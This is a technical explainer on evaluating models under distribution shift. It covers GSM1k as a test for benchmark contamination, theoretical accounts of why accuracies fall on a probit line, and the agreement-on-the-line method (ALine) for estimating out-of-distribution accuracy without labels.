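GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became a standard test of reasoning in language models. Because the problems are public, a model may have trained on them (test-set contamination). To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote a new version, GSM1k, and kept it private, as described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Like ImageNetV2, GSM1k is a reproduction of an existing dataset.

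Human annotators wrote the GSM1k problems without help from language models, aiming for the same number of solution steps as in GSM8K. Reviewers checked the answers, and the team selected 1,205 problems with answers similar in size to those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GSM1k is therefore probably no harder than GSM8K.

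In a test of 63 models, whose GSM8K accuracy ranged from 1% to 93%, those that scored higher on GSM8K also tended to score higher on GSM1k. No model scored more than 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but models with similar GSM8K scores could differ noticeably on GSM1k.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% |
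| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

For a model with about 80% accuracy, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about 3 points in either direction, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The pattern across model families is stronger evidence, because nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both tests.

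#### How contamination puts a model below the line

Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems and has memorized the answers to a random 15% of GSM8K. It gets all of the memorized problems right and 60% of the other 85%, for a GSM8K score of 66%. Its GSM1k score is still 60%. On a plot with GSM8K on the horizontal axis, contamination has moved the model 6 points to the right without moving it up, so it lies below the line for uncontaminated models. Contamination of the OOD test would move a model up instead, making it look unusually robust.

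In Recht and colleagues' terms, this is a large adaptivity gap, which they didn't find in image classifiers. The gap also varies between models, so it adds scatter around the line.

But memorization explains only part of the gaps on GSM1k. If a model has seen the GSM8K test problems, it should give their text a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues measured this probability and found a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in accuracy. Some models don't fit this explanation. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, but its accuracy barely dropped. Mixtral-8x22B and its instruction-tuned version gave the test text the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet both lost between 2 and 3 points.

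A developer can also raise a GSM8K score without training on the test, for example by collecting similar problems or choosing the checkpoint that scores best. Either would put a model below the line, so being there suggests contamination but doesn't prove it. A strong model could also have seen the test and still lie on the line if it can solve new problems of the same difficulty. Zhang's team favors this explanation for Mistral Large, because the company seems unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for only its largest model.

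The comparison includes two models trained for mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or good steps. With the standard prompt, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL scored 82.6% on GSM8K and 75.4% on GSM1k, while DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored only 18.7% and 21.7%. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 76.0% and 69.6% with a different prompt and answer format, so formatting probably caused most of its apparent failures with the standard prompt. Under the second prompt, the two models dropped by 7.4 and 6.4 points, the largest drops among the models tested.

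The Math-Shepherd model gave the test text a relatively low probability, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model, which scored individual steps of its solutions, may have passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems. The two models are small and also had specialized mathematical training, so we can't tell from them whether reinforcement learning itself lowers a model's accuracy on the new test relative to the line. In the DeepSeek result, changing the prompt raised the model's score by 57 points on GSM8K and 48 on GSM1k, so the model went from scoring higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K to scoring lower.

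## Mathematical explanations of the line

A theory of the line has to explain how a shift affects different models relative to each other. A bound on each model's loss of accuracy doesn't do this. In 2020, Mania and Sra approached the problem through the overlap between models' errors, with almost no assumptions about the data. In 2021, Miller and colleagues assumed a very simple model of the data and calculated in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy from it.

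### Models that get the same examples right

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), Mania and Sra prove that raw accuracies must lie near a line if two conditions hold. First, when two models are compared, the share of examples that only the weaker one gets right, which they call the dominance probability, is small. Second, the shift doesn't much change how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs.

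Suppose model A has 60% ID accuracy, model B has 70%, and A is never right where B is wrong. Then B's lead comes entirely from the 10% of examples that only B gets right. If the shift changes the frequency of such examples by at most a fifth, they will make up 8% to 12% of the OOD examples, so B will lead by 8 to 12 points OOD.

The share of examples that both models get right can change by any amount. If it falls from 60% to 45%, both models lose 15 points of accuracy and B's lead stays the same, so the line can lie far below the diagonal.

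Testing for a line requires a third model. Suppose model C has 80% ID accuracy and is right on every example that B gets right, so that its OOD accuracy is 8 to 12 points higher than B's. A straight line fits worst when B's OOD accuracy is 12 points above A's and C's is only 8 points above B's. A line from A to C is then 10 points above A at B's ID accuracy, so B lies 2 points above the line. Raising the line by 1 point reduces the largest error to 1 point.

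The general result for three such models, with ID accuracies $\mu_1 \leq \mu_2 \leq \mu_3$, is

$$r \leq \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2} \cdot \frac{2(\mu_3 - \mu_2)(\mu_2 - \mu_1)}{\mu_3 - \mu_1}.$$

Here $r$ is the middle model's vertical distance from the line through the other two, $\delta_1$ is the largest relative fall in any pattern's frequency, and $\delta_2$ is the largest relative rise. In the example, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both 0.2 and the last fraction is 0.1, which gives 0.02, or 2 points. The full version adds small terms for patterns that are rare or absent in the ID data.

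#### Why both conditions are needed

If A is sometimes right where B is wrong, B's lead is how often only B is right minus how often only A is right, and the shift can change both frequencies. In the table, the ID accuracies are still 60% and 70%, and each frequency can again change by up to a fifth.

| Only A right (ID) | Only B right (ID) | Possible OOD lead of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 8.0 to 12.0 points |
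| 4% | 14% | 6.4 to 13.6 points |
| 18% | 28% | 0.8 to 19.2 points |

In the last row, the two models make their errors independently, so the same 10-point lead on the ID data is a weak predictor of the lead on the OOD data.

Similar errors aren't enough on their own to put models on a line either. Mania and Sra construct three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. On both distributions, each stronger model gets right every example that a weaker one does. The share of examples that only the two stronger models get right rises from 10% to 40% under the shift. The OOD accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, so the middle model is 20 points off the line through the other two.

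### How similar real models are

Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested. The dominance probability was below 9% for every pair of models and below 5% for 76% of pairs, and it tended to be lower when the accuracies were further apart. For comparison, two models with 60% and 80% accuracy would have a dominance probability of 12% if their errors were independent.

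Among 30 CIFAR-10 models, the dominance probability (the probability that the less accurate of two models classifies an example correctly and the more accurate one doesn't) was below 8% for every pair and at most 4% for most. This is weaker evidence that the models are similar, because the dominance probability can't exceed the more accurate model's error rate, and these models make few errors. Two models with 93% and 95% accuracy would have a dominance probability of only 4.7% even if their errors were independent.

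To check the second condition, they compared how often each of 274,560 three-model patterns occurred on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Every ImageNetV2 frequency was at least 69% of the ImageNet frequency minus 0.5 percentage points, and at most 138% of it plus 0.8 points. If three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, a shift within these limits can move the middle model off the line through the other two by the following amounts.

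| Dominance probability | Possible miss of the middle model |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most 5.5 points |
| Up to 5% | At most 8.4 points |
| 12% to 18% (independent errors) | 16.3 points in one constructed case |

In the constructed case, the model with 60% ID accuracy does better on the OOD data than the one with 70%. Similarity therefore rules out some large departures from the line, but it doesn't explain why real models follow the line so closely. Over the full accuracy range of 21% to 83%, the paper's general bound allows deviations of about 11 points. Real models deviate from the best line through the raw accuracies by at most 4.4 points, and from the probit line by at most 1 point.

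The argument also gives no reason to prefer the probit scale. Two straight segments fit the raw accuracies about as well as one line fits the probit-transformed accuracies, with an R² of 0.997 compared with 0.998. Mania and Sra suggest that the good probit fit could be partly a coincidence, because the probit curve runs close to the limit of what their conditions allow.

The conditions are also stricter than necessary. Some rare patterns are much more common on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10, and a limit that covers them has to allow an increase of 170% plus 2 points. For models that span 15 points of ID accuracy, the general bound then allows errors of about 11 points, which makes it almost useless, yet this shift has one of the tightest lines measured. On ImageNet, Mania and Sra left out a 67th model, based on Fisher vectors, because about 5% of the patterns involving it fell outside their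 limits, but it still lies close to the line.

A developer can't easily use the result to predict whether a new shift will have a line, because measuring the OOD patterns takes labeled OOD data and several trained models. With those, the developer could already plot the accuracies and check for a line directly.

#### Similar errors in language models

Studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 also find that errors overlap, though none tests the argument about shifts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected at random. More accurate models agreed more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that similarity rose with capability even after removing the agreement expected from accuracy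 alone.

A low dominance probability means that there are few questions that only the weaker model gets right, which is different from models sharing wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that models can share many of their errors even when the strongest model does worse than a weaker one on a fair number of questions. The best of its 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%, so on 7.9% of questions the best model was wrong and a weaker one was right. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

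#### Models above the line

The argument also suggests that a model could leave the line by making different errors from earlier models, or by being right on kinds of examples that are much more common in the OOD data. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP makes different errors from earlier models but didn't test this. The unusual errors that Andreassen and colleagues found in pretrained models fit the guess, though one of the models that made them was close to the line.

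### A line derived from Gaussian data

Miller and colleagues derive a probit line from a simple model of the data. There are two equally common labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The inputs with each label form a round cloud, centered at $\mu$ for one label and at $-\mu$ for the other:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\; \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with

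$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

The factor $\alpha$ rescales the distance between the clouds, and $\gamma$ rescales the noise. The term $\beta\Delta$ also moves the centers a distance $\beta$ in the direction of a random unit vector $\Delta$.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the input $x$ by a weight in $\theta$, add up the results to get $\theta^\top x$, and predict the label from the sign of this sum. The derivation has four steps.

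1. The classifier is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. On ID data, this quantity has a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of $\theta$.
2. The probability that it is positive is the ID accuracy,
$$\text{acc}_{ID} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$
so the probit transform of the accuracy is the mean divided by the standard deviation.
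3. Putting $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ into the same formula gives the OOD accuracy:
$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$
4. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The probability that the cosine is larger than $z$, in either direction, is at most $2e^{-dz^2/2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $z$ gives the theorem.

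With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID})\right| \leq \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The classifier therefore lies near a probit line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The slope depends only on the shift, and training affects only $\theta$. As long as the training data carry no information about $\Delta$, any change in regularization, training time or training-set size moves the classifier along the line, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

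With $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.004 probit units for $d = 100{,}000$ and 0.14 for $d = 100$. If $\alpha = 0.7$, the line predicts 81.5% OOD accuracy for a classifier with 90% ID accuracy. Under the bound, the actual OOD accuracy is within about 0.1 percentage points of this prediction for $d = 100{,}000$, but can be anywhere from 77.7% to 84.9% for $d = 100$.

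For the bound to hold for all $N$ classifiers in a plot at once, it is enough to replace $2/\delta$ with $2N/\delta$. Because $N$ is inside a logarithm, going from one classifier to 3,000 raises the bound at 100,000 dimensions only from 0.004 to 0.008.

In simulations, linear classifiers followed the predicted line closely. So did nearest neighbors and random forests, which the theorem doesn't cover. Miller and colleagues suggest that a similar proof might work for such methods if they separate the two clouds with a nearly flat boundary.

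Unlike the line fitted to ImageNetV2 results, which has an intercept of −0.309, the theorem's line has no intercept, so a classifier with 50% ID accuracy also has about 50% OOD accuracy. This fits a task with two balanced labels, where guessing gives 50%, but guessing among ImageNetV2's 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. The theorem reproduces the straight line on probit axes but not its position when a task has many classes.

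### What breaks the Gaussian result

The proof requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifier. If someone who knows $\theta$ chooses $\Delta$ to point directly against it, the cosine is −1 in any number of dimensions. In the example above, the classifier with 90% ID accuracy would then lose another 0.5 probit units and have 65.4% OOD accuracy instead of 81.5%. Adversarial images are similar because an attacker designs them for a particular model. A shift can have the same effect without an attacker if it reverses a spurious feature that many models rely on.

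If pretraining data contain information about $\Delta$, training can turn $\theta$ toward it. The two are then no longer independent, and the second term of the OOD formula becomes positive, which helps OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution whose centers had also moved in the direction $\Delta$. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. For each amount of extra data, the models seemed to follow a separate line, although the theorem no longer guarantees one. This resembles the separate lines for ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 and for pretrained models on iWildCam.

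#### Noise with a different shape

The third way to break the result is to change the shape of the noise. The covariance matrix describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. If it is $\Sigma$ on the ID data and $\Sigma'$ on the OOD data, and the centers stay where they are, the probit accuracies are

$$\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma'\theta}}.$$

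Their ratio is the same for every classifier only if $\Sigma'$ is a multiple of $\Sigma$. Even adding simple noise can violate this condition. Suppose the first input number has a mean of ±1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.01. A classifier that uses either number alone has a probit accuracy of 1. The table compares adding noise of variance 1 to both numbers with doubling the variance of each.

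| Classifier uses | ID accuracy | Same noise added to both | Each variance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 84.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Second number | 84.1% | 54.0% | 76.0% |

The second number is informative only because it normally varies so little, and the equal noise swamps it. A classifier that relies on such inputs needs large weights, so penalizing large weights should help on the noisy data. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, the linear classifiers with the highest OOD accuracy had a stronger penalty on the squared size of their weights. In this setting, regularization moves a model off the line as well as along it.

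The team tested the prediction about covariance on CIFAR-10 with the same trained models. The R² was 0.44 for isotropic noise, which varies equally in every direction, and 0.93 for noise of similar strength with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images.

This is the best experimental support for the Gaussian model, because the team derived the prediction from the theory and then created a new shift to test it. It is still only one comparison. Neighboring pixels in images tend to have similar colors, so the matched noise also looks smoother than isotropic noise, and networks may react to this smoothness for reasons the theory leaves out. Matching covariance also isn't a general requirement for a line, since adding fog to CIFAR-10 images does more than rescale their covariance and still produces a tight line.

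### Exact lines for regression error

In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) derive exact lines for regression, where a model predicts a number and is scored by its squared error. They consider covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

Ordinary linear regression shows the idea. With $n$ input numbers, $m$ training examples and label noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the expected test error is

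$$E = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 \cdot \frac{n}{m - n - 1} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training inputs along their $i$th principal direction, and $r_i$ is the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. On ID data, $r_i = \lambda_i$ and the last factor is 1, so the OOD error is the ID error times the average of $r_i/\lambda_i$. The amount of training data changes only the middle factor, which is the same for both errors.

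For example, suppose the training inputs have a variance of 2 in half of the directions and 0.5 in the other half, and the shift swaps these variances. The average ratio of OOD variance to training variance is $(0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125$. With 100 input numbers and a noise variance of 1, increasing the training set from 301 to 1,101 examples lowers the ID error from 0.5 to 0.1 and the OOD error from 1.06 to 0.21.

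The paper's main result is for random-feature regression, which is closer to a neural network. The model passes the inputs through one layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, and training adjusts only the output weights. As the number of random features varies, the OOD error is

$$E_{OOD} = E_0 + \text{slope}\cdot E_{ID},$$

where $E_0$ and the slope don't depend on the number of features. The result is exact in the limit where the numbers of inputs, training examples and features all grow in proportion. It requires Gaussian inputs, more features than training examples, and no ridge regularization (a penalty on large output weights). Simulations with 512 input numbers agree well with it.

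When the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the theory also predicts a slope of at least 1 if the shift moves variation toward directions that varied little in training, which makes the task harder, and at most 1 if it does the opposite. ImageNet models show the same pattern in raw accuracy, with a slope above 1 for a grayscale version of the test images and below 1 for the easier reproduction that uses the pictures workers selected most often. The agreement is only qualitative, since the theorem is about squared error, not accuracy.

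Ridge regularization bends the line only slightly, but the relation is strongly curved when there are fewer features than training examples. The slope also depends on the ratio of the input dimension to the number of training examples, so models trained on different amounts of data generally fall on different lines. But on CIFAR-10, models trained on random subsets of very different sizes fell on the same line. The result therefore explains the effect of model width better than the effect of training set size.

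The random-feature result makes it less surprising that methods other than deep learning follow the line, since a random-feature model learns no features of its own. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of model to study when disagreement between models out of distribution is also linearly related to their disagreement in distribution.

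### Why nonlinear networks behave like the linear case

The hardest question is why a neural network on real images should behave like a linear classifier on Gaussian data. Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, but that layer acts on features computed by the rest of the network, and these differ between networks. If a network's scores for two classes are roughly normal, its probit accuracy is again a mean divided by a standard deviation. A shift multiplies this ratio by some factor, and networks share a line like the theorem's only if the factor is about the same for all of them. In the Gaussian model it is the same, because every classifier receives the same inputs and the shift rescales them in the same way. Nobody has shown why the factor should be similar for a deep ResNet and a nearest-neighbor classifier on photographs.

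Similar models might respond to a shift in similar ways. Mania and Sra's argument assumes this similarity and leaves open whether it comes from the training data, the types of model or something else. They also ask whether models can follow a line in practice without being similar. In the Gaussian model they can. If the centers are three standard deviations from the origin, two linear classifiers with 84% accuracy can have scores whose correlation within each class is only about 0.11. Their errors are then nearly independent, yet both classifiers lie on the probit line. Similar errors can therefore produce a line but are not necessary for one.

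The theories also don't predict which natural shifts will produce a line. Miller and colleagues say that a good theory would explain why CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and fog produce precise lines while isotropic noise doesn't. They suggest classifying shifts by the process that generates them, since a covariance matrix can't capture every difference between two photo collections.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) develops theory for a different setting, linear classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. It measures performance as the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. OOD performance is close to linear in a covariance-weighted similarity between the classifier and one fitted to the OOD data, with an R² of 0.98. Weighting by a different covariance matrix lowers the R² to 0.83, so the shape of the covariance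 matters here too. Computing the similarity requires a classifier fitted to the OOD data, whereas accuracy on the line needs only a model's ID accuracy once the line is fitted.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) adapts a 2022 formula by Canatar and colleagues for the out-of-distribution error of kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarities to training examples. The formula splits the error into bias, variance and irreducible noise. It depends on how the functions that describe the training data overlap on the new data. Researchers can calculate this overlap for a fixed kernel, but not for a network that learns its features during training.

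## Estimating accuracy without labels from the agreement between models

Fitting the accuracy line for a new shift requires labeled OOD data, and a developer with enough labels to fit it could measure the model's OOD accuracy directly. More often, the new data come without labels. For example, a hospital with a new scanner soon has plenty of images, but reliable diagnoses only for those that experts have reviewed.

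Yu and colleagues group methods for predicting OOD accuracy from unlabeled data by what they measure: the model's confidence, the distance between the training data and the new data, or the agreement between models. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models make the same prediction, so computing it requires no labels. In 2022, Baek and colleagues found that the line relating in-distribution to OOD agreement is often almost the same as the line for accuracy. Where this holds, a developer can estimate the accuracy line from agreement, without OOD labels.

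### Agreement on the line

An agreement plot has one point for each pair of models, with their ID agreement on the horizontal axis and their OOD agreement on the vertical axis, both on the probit scale. Baek's team compared such plots with accuracy plots for the same neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks. They found a pattern with three parts, which they call agreement on the line:

1. When the accuracy line is tight (an R² of at least 0.95), agreement also lies close to a line.
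2. In these cases, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When the accuracy line is loose (an R² of at most 0.75), the agreement line is similarly loose.

The table gives both lines for the eight shifts in their main analysis. They used 50 models for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for each of the others.

| OOD data | Accuracy: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² |
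|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.974 |
| FMoW, later years | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
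| Camelyon17, another hospital | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam, other cameras | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |

The R² limits in the list only sort these eight shifts into two groups. Across all the benchmarks, the two lines gradually get closer as R² rises.

The slopes differ by less than 0.04 for five of the six tight shifts, and by 0.07 for the sixth, CIFAR-10.2. To test whether such differences could be due to chance, the team drew 1,000 random sets of ten models and compared the two slopes in each. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only for CIFAR-10.2. But ten models give an imprecise slope. The interval for ImageNetV2 runs from −0.07 to 0.06, so the test could easily have missed a small real difference.

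On Camelyon17, where the shift is between hospitals and accuracy doesn't follow a clear line, the lines fitted to accuracy and to agreement happen to be nearly the same. But each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so neither predicts a particular model's accuracy well.

The match between the lines doesn't follow from accuracy on the line. Two models with 80% accuracy can agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of inputs, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues had already found that ID agreement roughly equals ID accuracy for two networks with the same architecture and different random seeds, if the networks' combined confidence matches how often they are right. Baek's team also paired networks with different architectures, and checkpoints from a single training run. Agreement didn't equal accuracy for most of these pairs, but the agreements still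 fell on the line.

The matching slopes and intercepts seemed to be specific to neural networks. Classical methods such as nearest neighbors and random forests share the networks' accuracy line. But when Baek and colleagues paired models within each of these families, the agreement line did not match the accuracy line, even where the points fell close to a line. Random-feature models came closest, with a similar slope on some shifts, such as CIFAR-10.2.

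### The ALine algorithms

Baek and colleagues built two estimators on this finding. The simpler one, ALine-S, needs a set of models, labeled ID validation data and unlabeled OOD data.

1. Measure the ID accuracy of each model, and the ID and OOD agreement of each pair.
2. Fit a line to the probit-transformed agreements by least squares:
$$\hat{a}, \hat{b} = \arg\min_{a,b} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{OOD}(h_i,h_j)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{ID}(h_i,h_j)) - b\right)^2.$$
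3. Check that the agreements lie close to this line. If they don't, the accuracy line is probably loose too, and the estimates are unreliable.
4. Put each model's ID accuracy into the fitted line:
$$\text{acc}_{OOD}(h) \approx \Phi\left(\hat{a}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(h)) + \hat{b}\right).$$

The check in step 3 also helps in choosing between models. If the agreement points lie close to a line, the accuracy points probably do too, so the model with the highest ID accuracy is a reasonable choice for the new data.

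ALine-S gives two models with the same ID accuracy the same estimate, even if one of them disagrees with the other models unusually often on the OOD data. ALine-D makes use of that information. If accuracy and agreement share a line, the intercept cancels when we subtract a pair's agreement from its average accuracy, which leaves

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(h'))}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{OOD}(h,h')) + \hat{a}\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(h'))}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{ID}(h,h'))\right).$$

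The right-hand side can be measured without OOD labels. With $n$ models there are $n(n-1)/2$ such equations in $n$ unknown OOD accuracies, which ALine-D solves for by least squares. The solution is unique only if there are at least three models.

For example, if two models both have 90% ID accuracy and agree on 90% of ID inputs, the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 predicts 81.4% OOD accuracy for each, and ALine-S uses that as its estimate. If the two models agree on only 79% of the OOD images, the pair's equation in ALine-D gives an average OOD accuracy of 79%. ALine-D's final estimates also depend on how often each model agrees with each of the others.

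Baek's team found that fewer than 15 models were usually enough when in-distribution and out-of-distribution agreement were strongly linearly correlated, which limits the compute needed to evaluate a single model. Checkpoints from a single training run also work, though less well. With checkpoints, the average error was 2.2 percentage points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 points for collections of independently trained models.

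#### What a mismatch in slope costs

A model with 95% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. On CIFAR-10.1, the accuracy line gives $0.842 \times 1.645 - 0.216 = 1.169$, or 87.9% OOD accuracy. The agreement line gives $0.857 \times 1.645 - 0.205 = 1.205$, or 88.6%. A developer without OOD labels would overestimate the model's accuracy by less than a point.

On CIFAR-10.2, the accuracy line gives 83.6% and the agreement line gives 87.6%, so the developer would expect the model to be wrong on 12.4% of images when the real figure is about 16.4%. The agreement lines put the model's accuracy only about a point lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10.1, while the accuracy lines put it more than four points lower. The developer would not catch this error with the check in step 3, because the agreement line for CIFAR-10.2 has an R² of 0.996.

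#### Errors compared with other estimators

Baek and colleagues compared ALine with methods that use a single model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Difference of confidence (DoC) estimates OOD accuracy as the model's ID accuracy minus the drop in its average confidence from ID to OOD data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labeled ID data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples above it equals the model's ID accuracy. It then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD examples above the same threshold. A cruder method uses the OOD agreement between two models as the estimate of their average OOD accuracy. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

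| OOD data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DoC | OOD agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
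| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

ALine's advantage over ATC is small on most of the tight shifts, and ATC is better on ImageNetV2. ALine's estimates are about equally good for weak and strong models, while ATC tends to be inaccurate for weak ones. Raw OOD agreement (last column) is a much worse estimate than ALine's on every tight shift, which shows how much the ID data contribute.

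ALine-D also did better than ATC on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, although nothing in the method justifies its estimates there. Baek's team had no explanation for this. On iWildCam, averaging the model's confidence on the OOD data did slightly better than ALine-D, with an error of 4.46 points.

The method also extends to scores other than accuracy. For 99 reading-comprehension models trained on SQuAD and tested on Amazon reviews, the team measured agreement by computing one model's F1 score with another model's answer as the reference. The agreement line had an R² of 0.94, and ALine-D's average error was 2.8 points.

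### Fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model

Most of the networks in these experiments had trained for a long time on the ID data. Today, developers more often fine-tune a large pretrained model, known as a foundation model, for a short time. Copies fine-tuned from the same weights may remain very similar and make the same mistakes on OOD data. Their agreement would then fall less than their accuracy, and the agreement line would be too high.

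Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways of making the copies differ: giving each copy different random starting weights for its final layer (the "head"), showing it the training data in a different order, or training it on a different random 10% of the data. They changed one of these at a time, and also varied the length of training so that the copies covered a range of ID accuracies.

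They trained linear probes on a fixed CLIP network for image classification and fine-tuned all the weights of two smaller language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, for language tasks. The agreement line came close to the accuracy line only when the copies of a model started from different randomly initialized heads. When the copies instead differed in data order or training subset, agreement was still strongly linear, but its line was too close to the diagonal.

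The table shows the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, a 10% error is 6 percentage points, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10-C | SQuAD to Amazon | SQuAD to Reddit | MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
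| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The differences between methods were smaller when fine-tuning changed the whole network. For fully fine-tuned CLIP models on CIFAR-10-C, the estimation error was high with both random heads (29%) and different subsets (34%). For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data, each of the three methods made the lines match. This fits the idea that copies need to move far enough apart during training, but Saxena and colleagues offer no theory of why the head's starting point matters so much.

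A linear probe is a linear model, so these results also limit the claim that the match is specific to neural networks. Baek's linear models worked directly on pixels and didn't show the match. Saxena's did, but they worked on features that a neural network had computed.

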